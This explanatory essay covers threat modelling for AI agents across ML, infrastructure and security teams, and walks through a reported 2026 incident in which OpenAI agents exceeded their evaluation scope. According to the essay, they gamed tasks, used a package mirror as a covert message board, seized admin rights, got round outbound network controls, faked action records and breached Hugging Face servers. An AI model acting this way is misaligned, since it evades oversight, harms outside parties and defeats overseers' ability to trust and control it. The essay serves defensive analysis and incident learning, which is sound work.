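# How machine-learning, infrastructure and security teams agree on threat models for AI agents

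## What a threat model is, and what each team brings to it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Organisations that build or run agents usually divide the work among three teams. A machine-learning team trains and tests the models, and writes the tasks and the code that scores them. An infrastructure team runs the computers, networks and internal services that the agents use. A security team sets access rules, looks for intruders and responds to them.

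Machine-learning, infrastructure and security teams each have their own ways of deciding what could go wrong. Security engineers call the written result a threat model. It describes what needs protecting, who or what could threaten it and by which paths, which controls protect it, and what assumptions the team is making. Agents make it hard for the three teams to keep separate accounts. This difficulty became public in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026).

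### The vocabulary

Practitioners use terms such as "harness" and "scaffold" loosely. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a question one of its writers posted online about what people meant by them. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026), an experiment on whether coding models cheat, gives usable definitions. The model takes in text and returns text, and never acts on its own. The harness is the software around it, which supplies instructions and tools and carries out the actions. It sends the model the task and a list of tools. If the model's reply includes a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the history and sends everything back. The loop ends when a reply includes no tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness, and combining it with a Claude model makes an agent. Harnesses can also stop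 and ask a person to approve an action, so a security control may be in software that the security team has never looked at.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should contain everything the agent does. Gui used a disposable container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own files, and ran the agent there under an account without administrative rights. Egress means the traffic leaving an environment and the routes it can take. Gui blocked egress at the container's edge because the agents had to repair bugs and could otherwise have downloaded the published fixes.

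A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) describes it as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. One example, from the No Starch Press textbook chapter *AI Threats*, is the boundary between the environment where engineers try out models and the one that serves customers, which untested code should not cross.

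Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In one early case that Rogero cites, a simulated boat sped in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing its race. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that coding agents may write the expected test outputs into the program instead of solving the problem.

Gui's experiment also implies a threat model, in which the known fix for each bug must be protected from the agent. The agent could reach the fix through the network, the project's version history or a stray copy on the disk. The controls are the blocked egress, a history stripped of later changes and a machine with very little software on it. A model may still remember the fix from its training data, which Gui counts as honest work.

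Security specialists would find it slightly odd to see the agent named as the adversary, partly because the word "threat" has two meanings. Shostack noted in 2008 that people use it for both the person attacking a system and the thing that might go wrong. A machine-learning engineer who hears only the first meaning can truthfully answer that nobody is attacking the evaluation. The standard definition of threat modeling is also narrow. *What is threat modeling?*, in the Threat Modeling Manifesto written by a group of practitioners, gives the purpose as highlighting concerns about security and privacy. That definition excludes a wrong test score, which may be the machine-learning team's main concern.

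### Training, evaluation and deployment

Agents run in three settings. In training, the agent attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In evaluation, people measure a model without changing it. In deployment, the agent does work for users on systems that matter to them. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog distinguishes the settings by what does the judging: a reward model in training, a grader in testing, and a monitor in deployment.

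The harm from a reward hack depends on the setting. In training, the hack earns a high score, so later versions of the model are more likely to repeat it, which Rogero calls almost a tautology. In evaluation, it misleads anyone who relies on the score. In deployment, the agent has access to things that people own. Gui points out that the agent's searches found only a bare container image in the experiment, but on a developer's workstation the same searches would reach the home directory, other projects and stored credentials. An organisation that writes one threat model for "the agent" without specifying the setting therefore omits most of what determines the harm.

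### Shostack's four questions

Adam Shostack, who led the design of a version of Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, worked out four questions between 2006 and 2014 that now organise much of the field. A group first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" It then decides how to respond to each problem, and finally asks "Did we do a good job?" Shostack (2024) defends nearly every word of this casual-looking phrasing in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

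The first question uses "we" because an early version used "you", which made security something consultants did to other people. It uses "working on" because "building" would lead the group to reopen everything already built, where changes take a lot of work. A whiteboard sketch is a good enough answer. For an agent evaluation, it might show a model, a harness, a container, a grader and whatever the container can reach.

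The second question is deliberately worded without "threat", so people who would argue about terminology, or who think they know nothing about security, can still say what might go wrong. The same document can then cover wrong scores and cluster failures as well as break-ins.

A group can answer the third question, "What are we going to do about it?", by choosing to reduce a risk, remove its cause, pass it to someone else or accept it. Shostack doesn't count the repair work as part of threat modelling, because teams that do come to see it as slow and heavy. The last question began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find any threats, did we file tickets) and grew to cover whether the people involved would do the exercise again. In the Manifesto's version, the question is whether the job was "good enough". Shostack thinks that wording helps beginners but draws attention away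 from the long run.

Because these questions are so open, each team can answer the second one with only the things it already fears and think its answer is sufficient. Shostack wrote in 2008 that Microsoft had a similar problem. Even when experts brainstormed, doubts remained about whether their list was complete and whether another session would produce the same one, so Microsoft adopted a checklist.

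### STRIDE

The STRIDE checklist dates from 1 April 1999, when Microsoft employees Kohnfelder and Garg published *The threats to our products* (1999) in an internal company journal. The paper stayed out of public view for more than a decade. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* calls the checklist revolutionary because it was the first to structure the search for threats; a paper on smart cards that Shostack co-wrote at around the same time only shared its expert authors' conclusions. STRIDE is an acronym of the checklist's six categories. The agent examples below are hypothetical.

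| Category | Meaning | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under another identity | An agent uses an engineer's access token, and the log shows the engineer |
| Tampering | Changing data without the right to | An agent edits the tests that decide its score |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving a trace to the actor | Fifty agents share one account, and one of them deletes a dataset |
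| Information disclosure | Seeing what one has no right to see | An agent reads the reference solutions |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Agents fill the disk of a service that other teams need |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more rights than one should have | An agent becomes administrator of the system that starts its containers |

By 2008 Microsoft's engineers were applying the list to a data flow diagram of the system, usually with 10 to 150 elements. They drew trust boundaries as dotted lines, then went through the elements and asked which categories of threat tend to affect each type. Data stores, for example, are prone to tampering, and stores of logs are also prone to repudiation. The method was for people outside security. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) taught developers, testers and program managers how to get from a diagram to a set of threats. The company's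 earlier advice, to "think like an attacker", had meant nothing to many of them, and Shostack suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see why. He did not claim that the six categories were universal. They covered the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to change the list, as later frameworks for AI agents have done.

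The 1999 paper's definition of a threat suits agents because it covers any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that has an undesirable effect on the system. Teams can therefore write down a threat without first settling what the agent intends. But Kohnfelder and Garg set apart one group of problems that they said software could not fully address, in which people misuse rights they legitimately hold. They wrote that a product can do very little against an administrator who turns rogue, and that the harm is more often unintentional, as when an administrator browses the web with full privileges. An agent with valid credentials that strays outside its task belongs in this group, which the six categories handle worst.

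### What each team protects

The machine-learning team makes sure that evaluation scores measure what they are supposed to measure, and the problem it usually faces is a flawed task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. When a strong model fails all of a hundred trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first. In another case, a Claude model "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. People who often handle such cases learn to treat strange agent behaviour as evidence about the task. They are usually right, but this habit makes them slow to suspect an intrusion.

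For the infrastructure team, the assets are working machines and the budget that pays for them. When Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of cluster errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the problem to a setting that killed a container as soon as it exceeded its memory allocation. Failures fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits. An infrastructure engineer sees an agent that exhausts a machine as a capacity problem, whereas under STRIDE the same event would be classed as denial of service.

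The security team considers who might attack the system. *AI Threats* lists criminals, scammers and state-backed groups. It marks the server through which administrators reach production as a target, because whoever controls it could alter a model or steal a copy. A stolen copy is a serious loss because the model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. The team also worries about insiders, because they already have the access that an outsider has to steal. One of the book's diagrams shows trust increasing towards the centre. The user's browser gets little trust, the interface that receives requests gets a moderate amount, and the databases and the model get the most, on the grounds that processes there can be expected to work as intended.

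An agent upsets that picture because it sits at the centre and its processes may not work as intended. It is a workload that writes its own commands, so nobody can say in advance how much memory or network capacity it will need. It is also a user, and *AI Threats* predicts that future assistants will operate a person's other applications as if they were that person. An attack may also begin at the agent. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security consultancy NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) argues that a model is at once an asset, a control and a potential threat actor, and should have no access to anything the organisation would deny to an attacker.

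Taken literally, the advice would leave an agent with hardly any tools, and nccdavid was writing about chatbots that strangers could manipulate. Most of those scenarios involve a human attacker. Gui's experiment had no attacker, yet nearly every model tested tried to get at the answers, some by probing the blocked network and the edges of the sandbox. Gui chose the 20 tasks to be hard enough to provoke cheating, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary work. But it shows that an agent can test its boundaries without being told to, which a threat model that lists only people will miss.

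### One package, three descriptions

In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Anthropic reports that some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, while others write the mathematics from scratch.

The machine-learning team would describe the installation as a choice of method. Both methods are legitimate, and the team can learn something about the model from which one it chooses. The team would worry about whether the package gives away the answer. That is unlikely here, but if the task were to fix a bug in a public library, a newer release of the library would contain the fix.

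The infrastructure team would describe a burst of downloads and a spike in memory use. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. The obvious fix is a higher limit, but an engineer who raises it to prevent crashes may also be making the test easier without knowing it. Anthropic found that extra headroom mostly prevented crashes up to about three times the specified resources. Beyond that, crashes fell by a further 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because agents could use methods that need more resources.

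To the security team, the agent has brought code by unknown authors into the organisation and run it with whatever credentials the container holds. The network connection used to download the code could also be used to send data out. The team would want a list of approved packages, or no connection at all.

All three teams might agree to use a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages. Packages then install faster and more reliably, and the sandbox doesn't need a direct internet connection. But all the sandboxes share the mirror, and it probably has its own internet connection for fetching new packages. A request from a sandbox to the mirror crosses a trust boundary. The machine-learning team sees the mirror as a tool, the infrastructure team sees it as a cache and the security team sees it as a control, and quite possibly none of them will ask what an agent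 could do to it.

Shostack is wary of a joint analysis. He holds that each team deals best with threats to the part it is working on, and warns that ever larger views of a system yield fewer findings that anyone can act on, though he allows that ideally the teams would work out the threats to the whole together. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, however, reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. Both claims rest on experience, and neither document includes measurements. Microsoft's claim seems the better guide for the mirror, because three teams could each write a competent threat model of their own part and all leave the mirror out.

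## How warnings passed between teams before the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI used a package mirror to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026 that dates these events, many to the minute. Staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before agents broke into Hugging Face. The report is the company's account of its own conduct. It names no individuals and seldom identifies a team, so it is only partly clear who told whom.

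### The intended design

OpenAI ran training and evaluation in a service that gave each run its own isolated container. The agent inside had ordinary tools, such as a command line, Python and sometimes a browser. Separate controls, which varied with the workload, determined what the container could reach. Some runs had no internet access, and others could read web pages through WebCache, an internal service that fetched them under central rules.

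The package mirror was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Agents needed a credential to use it, and many workloads shared the same one. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" and said network access was limited to installing packages.

OpenAI designed the controls to stop unauthorised outbound traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and make a model's network actions visible and attributable. These aims mostly concern traffic between a container and the outside, and OpenAI's list doesn't include messages between two containers through a service both can reach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate. An agent that looked around could therefore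 see what other agents had fetched. The shared credential also made actions harder to attribute, which is a repudiation threat in STRIDE.

### The first messages and the first sighting

Agents had been leaving files on Artifactory since at least 20 April. On 8 May, one of these agents tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI had unintentionally given that agent a task that depended on web links it couldn't open.

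On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left the first message, a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. From the next day, other agents came across such notes and began adding their own. They didn't need to bypass any access controls, because the credential that let them install packages also let them write files.

On 26 May agents got through Artifactory to the internet, partly by using information on the message board. Around the same time, OpenAI writes, an internal team observed an agent using the board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, what it decided or whom it told. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI said it "knew" in late May that its models were getting out. That is more than the technical report supports, because the observations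 came from one team, and the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board in July.

Agents in an unrelated workload also wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May, using WebCache and user credentials that other people had accidentally left public. OpenAI's timeline lists this as the earliest confirmed case of agents writing a file to an outside platform, about six and a half weeks before the breach. OpenAI has found no evidence that it led to the July intrusion, and doesn't say whether anyone noticed it at the time.

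### An alert traced to a test

The ExploitGym benchmark measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block such work in its products, to find out the most its models could do. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a check of which services on a network respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that the evaluation was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

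OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A likely reason is that people expect a hacking test to produce hacking, so tracing the sweep to ExploitGym seemed to explain it. The responders learned from the trace where the traffic came from, but not whether the sandbox was still secure. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they discovered the administrator takeover, which had happened about a day earlier.

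The advice may have looked better in June than it does in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many such alerts its research environment produced in a normal week, or how many were harmless. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". "Missed" is the wrong word for 27 June, because the responders described the activity accurately but didn't think it was a reason to stop.

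### The outage and the repair

Responders discovered the administrator takeover because the agents overloaded the Artifactory server, making it unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. The agents had held administrator rights for about nine days.

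OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the paths the agents had exploited. It reported the vulnerability to JFrog the same day.

OpenAI concedes that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". But on-call responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the outage investigation, and their finding did not reach those leaders. This is the clearest missed handover in the case, and the evidence for it comes from two of OpenAI's own statements.

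The loss probably affected the repair. Responders fixed the problem they knew about, which was stolen administrator rights. Three early attempts by agents to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server then failed. But agents in separate sandboxes still shared a server, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough to leave a message on it.

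OpenAI told the investigators that the rebuild had erased the old messages, but a rebuild could not remove what a model had already learned. The internal research model that later led the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. A machine-learning engineer who knew about the board might have asked whether the model would build another one, but responders who thought they were dealing with a compromised server had no obvious reason to ask.

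Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI approved the restart, but neither they nor OpenAI says who approved it or what that person had been told.

### The breach

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. The earliest agents in the investigators' data had started at around 21:00 the evening before, so the boundary may have held for only about three hours after that. By 16:01 on 8 July, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

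On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox and was trying to reach the internet. The agent then got around the controls through Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't mention any alert from the blocked attempt.

The first confirmed leak of internal data from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 on 11 July. By the time Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert at the company between the repair and 19 July. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation.

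Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Nothing published suggests that a person had noticed the attack and stepped in.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

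At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At first, OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own investigation, which had also turned up OpenAI's server name (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, credited its security team with discovering the activity internally and did not mention what staff had seen in May and June.

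### How long each step took

The table uses the times in OpenAI's timeline. The late-May sighting and the 27 June alert have no published clock time, so intervals involving them are accurate only to about a day.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First message on Artifactory, 12 May | An internal team notices, about 26 May | 14 days |
| An internal team notices | First security alert, 27 June | 32 days |
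| First security alert | First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Responders open an incident over Artifactory, 5 July | First leak from Hugging Face | 5 days 9 hours |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | First leak from Hugging Face | 3 days 5 hours |
| First leak from Hugging Face | Alert that starts the response, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| That alert | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

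The breach came about 46 days after the first sighting, and the first attempt to stop the runs came 54 days after it. For most of that time, someone at OpenAI had already seen agents sending messages and reaching the internet. Responders began stopping the runs on 19 July, the same day they treated an alert as serious, but five and a half hours was long enough for the agents to take the secrets.

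The end of the incident is harder to date. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. An organisation that wants to measure its response times would have to decide beforehand which kind of event counts as containment.

An earlier stop might not have prevented the breach. The July escape used a new flaw, and agents might have found it in a later test even if OpenAI had ended the June run. The late-May sighting probably offered the best chance to prevent the breach, because OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour involved. An inquiry then could have led the company to change the training as well as the server. OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

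### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI brought in two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger set.

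Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To check how complete the data were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

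These numbers describe July's board, which agents built after the repair and used to share stolen credentials and divide up the work of the attack. They make the missed finding of 27 June look more important, but responders in June may have seen something much smaller.

The investigation reveals almost nothing about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. Forlini gives a narrower window of 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the investigators' work covered those dates. They saw only one transcript from before the repair, in which an agent came across a message board on 26 June. It supports OpenAI's account of what the agents were doing but doesn't show how people responded. The seven agreed questions covered the models and the benchmark, but not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for repair. They therefore didn't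 cover the alert of 27 June or the restart of 7 July, although both fell within the period OpenAI set.

The investigation also had practical limits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that its analysis was often unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents in at least 96 transcripts had also faked records of actions, though the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The investigators could not question the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

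OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. This candor is probably a reason to trust the findings about agents more, but the disclosure also shows that the only outside check on the incident depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

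Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's own report includes essentially none of the models' verbatim reasoning and no reasoning by employees. The METR and Redwood report supplies the models' reasoning, including why an agent decided to join the attack, but readers still can't see why an on-call employee decided that the June evaluation could continue.

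### Which teams had the warnings

OpenAI's report doesn't divide these events among machine-learning, infrastructure and security teams, but its details allow reasonable guesses. The team that noticed the messages in late May may have worked on training, since the early incidents in the report came from training runs. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Researchers therefore knew about the pattern by August, but it isn't clear from this remark when they learned of it. The on-call staff who handled the port sweep seem to have been a security team, because a security tool alerted them. Whoever runs a service would normally be told first about an outage, which suggests that the infrastructure team was involved on 5 July.

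If these guesses are right, each team saw part of the problem: machine-learning staff saw strange behaviour in a model, security staff saw suspicious traffic from an authorised test, and infrastructure staff saw an overloaded server. A shared threat model that listed "agents use the package service to communicate" would have given them a common name for what they saw.

The lesson changes if these guesses are wrong. If the May team belonged to the security department, for example, as the staff of 27 June seem to have done, then the information failed to move up or across a single department, and better upward reporting would have helped more than a joint threat model. The evidence from 27 June and 5 July at least partly supports this reading, because it shows a gap between responders and their leaders, but the question can't be settled from OpenAI's published account.

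OpenAI's diagnosis gives some support to the first reading. OpenAI concludes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take people from several specialist teams. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company writes that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. The early July repair fits that pattern, since responders closed a hole in the server and evaluations resumed.

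OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who takes part in a response and who may pause a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. On 27 June, the on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required. That wording also suggests unclear rules, because it leaves open who would have decided if they had advised stopping.

### What has come out since

The August report mentions a separate, ongoing review of how OpenAI responds when models misbehave in training and evaluation. That review could answer most of the open questions about the missed handovers. OpenAI did not appear to have published the review's results by late November 2026.

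In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The new process might have helped in late May if the team that noticed the messages had nowhere obvious to report them, but OpenAI hasn't said whether that was the problem.

On 29 October OpenAI described its expanded monitoring system. It acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been active in the July evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. OpenAI had also replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors on. They would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt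 unexpected actions during training*.

No outside group has published a check of the replay's result, and it is unclear which event OpenAI counted the lead of just over 30 hours from. Agents first regained internet access about 76 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face, so OpenAI seems to have counted from a later escape, possibly on the night of 9 July. The replay also tests only whether an alert would have gone out, not whether people would have stopped the run. On 27 June, people read an alert and let the run continue.

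A more recent case, from September, is better evidence because people had to respond to it. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. By OpenAI's account, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

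After leaving OpenAI, where he led work on safety transparency, David Robinson wrote an essay saying the company fixes safety problems only after they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises the essay. Robinson had spent more than three years at the company, so his view deserves some weight, but his criticism is general and doesn't explain what happened on any of the dates above.

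Outside researchers may get another chance to investigate. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That condition would matter a great deal to anyone trying to find out who heard about the message board in June, because the answer probably depends on what employees remember.

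## Agreeing on what an agent may attempt

Hacking is normal in a hacking test only if the agents keep to their assigned targets. OpenAI's on-call staff may have assumed the agents would do so when they advised against stopping the June evaluation, but OpenAI has published no document that records this assumption. A joint threat model should begin with assumptions about the agent, because the other entries depend on them. For example, a team will protect a package server more if it expects agents to look for flaws in it than if it expects them to use it only for packages.

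Each assumption covers both capability, which is what the agent could do if it tried, and propensity, which is how often it tries in a given setting. Security teams usually plan around capability, since they can't count on an attacker's restraint. Machine-learning teams can measure both, but they need separate tests. ExploitGym tests capability. OpenAI didn't build a propensity test, which measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, until after the breach.

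### Misled, misused or exceeding its scope

An agent can do harm in three main ways. An outsider can plant text where the agent will read it, which security engineers call prompt injection. The user can ask the agent for something harmful. Or the agent can exceed its scope to finish a legitimate task, with no attacker involved. Scope means the targets, actions and networks the agent is authorised to use.

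The table gives the likely location of the evidence, though organisations divide their records differently.

| Threat | Evidence that identifies it | Team likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text misleads the agent | What the agent read just before it changed course, and who wrote it | Infrastructure, which logs what agents fetch, and security, which studies attackers |
| A user misuses the agent | The account, its history and the wording of the request | Security |
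| The agent exceeds its scope | The task, the scoring code, the model's reasoning and its behaviour in training | Machine learning |

An agent that logs in to a stranger's account may be following planted instructions, obeying a criminal or looking for the answer to a test. The connection looks the same in a network log in all three cases.

The July message board combined two of these threats. The agents that started it were exceeding their scope, and those that arrived later acted on text from outside their task. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. A threat model that covers only text planted by human attackers would miss messages from other agents.

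The distinction also affects which controls will help. Anthropic had its own incidents in 2026, when Claude models in hacking exercises attacked real organisations through an internet connection that should have been closed. It later ran two of its product safeguards on the records of three of these incidents. The first, a set of classifiers that stop users from turning Claude against other people, was triggered by the instructions alone because they described a hacking exercise, so it would also block legitimate hacking tests. The second looks for dangerous actions that the user probably didn't want. It would have denied 66% of the actions by one model, Mythos 5, and 55% by another, Opus 4.7, but only 7% by an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the third case looked too much like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic uses neither safeguard in hacking evaluations, because both raise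 too many flags there.

A team can't show that an agent exceeded its scope if nobody wrote the scope down. None of Anthropic's prompts named the systems in scope, and they falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks evaluators to state permitted targets, actions and networks in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas a false claim that there is no internet access may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it can reach is part of the exercise.

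### What the machine-learning team knows

In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved.

Part of this gap is unsurprising, because an agent that solves its task has little left to ask about. A task that no model has solved may also be very hard rather than impossible. But Wijk and colleagues found independently that the agents looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the experts who built ExploitGym had speculated that a few tasks might be impossible, so information about such tasks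 was probably available before the July run. The machine-learning team sees these tasks as defects to repair, but a list of them would show the security team which agents are most likely to test the sandbox.

The scoring code matters for the same reason. In an online discussion of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, readers noted that the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task within hours, but kept going because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. The published ExploitGym code does penalise such answers, though one reader suggested that OpenAI may have run a version without the check. A security team would have needed people who knew the scoring rules to tell it that the answers alone were the wrong thing to protect.

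Evaluators also control how long an agent can reason. OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning allowances, some far larger than its products offer. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board. The allowance therefore affected security, though the people who set it probably saw it as a question of cost and accuracy.

Training records contain earlier warnings. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its main research model and found that the model probed its surroundings more often as training went on. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by observing its outputs. It got access to the program, copied it and earned a reward.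 Agents sent each other unauthorised messages at about the same rate throughout the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

These patterns show that the evidence existed, but a reviewer in May might not have noticed it, because OpenAI found the patterns after the breach, when it knew what to look for. A security team that had seen the trend would have had a reason to plan for agents that had practised breaking in and been rewarded for it.

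The infrastructure team can contribute evidence about outages. Probing was especially common when the agent's expected tools or internet access were missing or broken, so an outage that an infrastructure engineer would record as lost computing time can also lead agents to test the sandbox's limits. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours while the internal research model was still working on it, and the model then looked for other targets.

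Anthropic reran that model from the moment it lost its target, with new instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty. It quit within four turns every time. In a separate incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Providing a working way to quit takes little effort, and the machine-learning and infrastructure teams probably have to build it together.

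### How much the harness changes

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym. The tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its level with the lighter prompts that OpenAI uses for research models.

The figure is a ratio, so the security team can't tell from it how many agents would still attack. "Can drop" describes what OpenAI saw in some experiments and may not be typical. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the effect of each is unknown. It also refers to the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding product, in another. If the ratio had held in July, about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack would still have joined, and a few agents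 can be enough for an attack when each shares what it finds.

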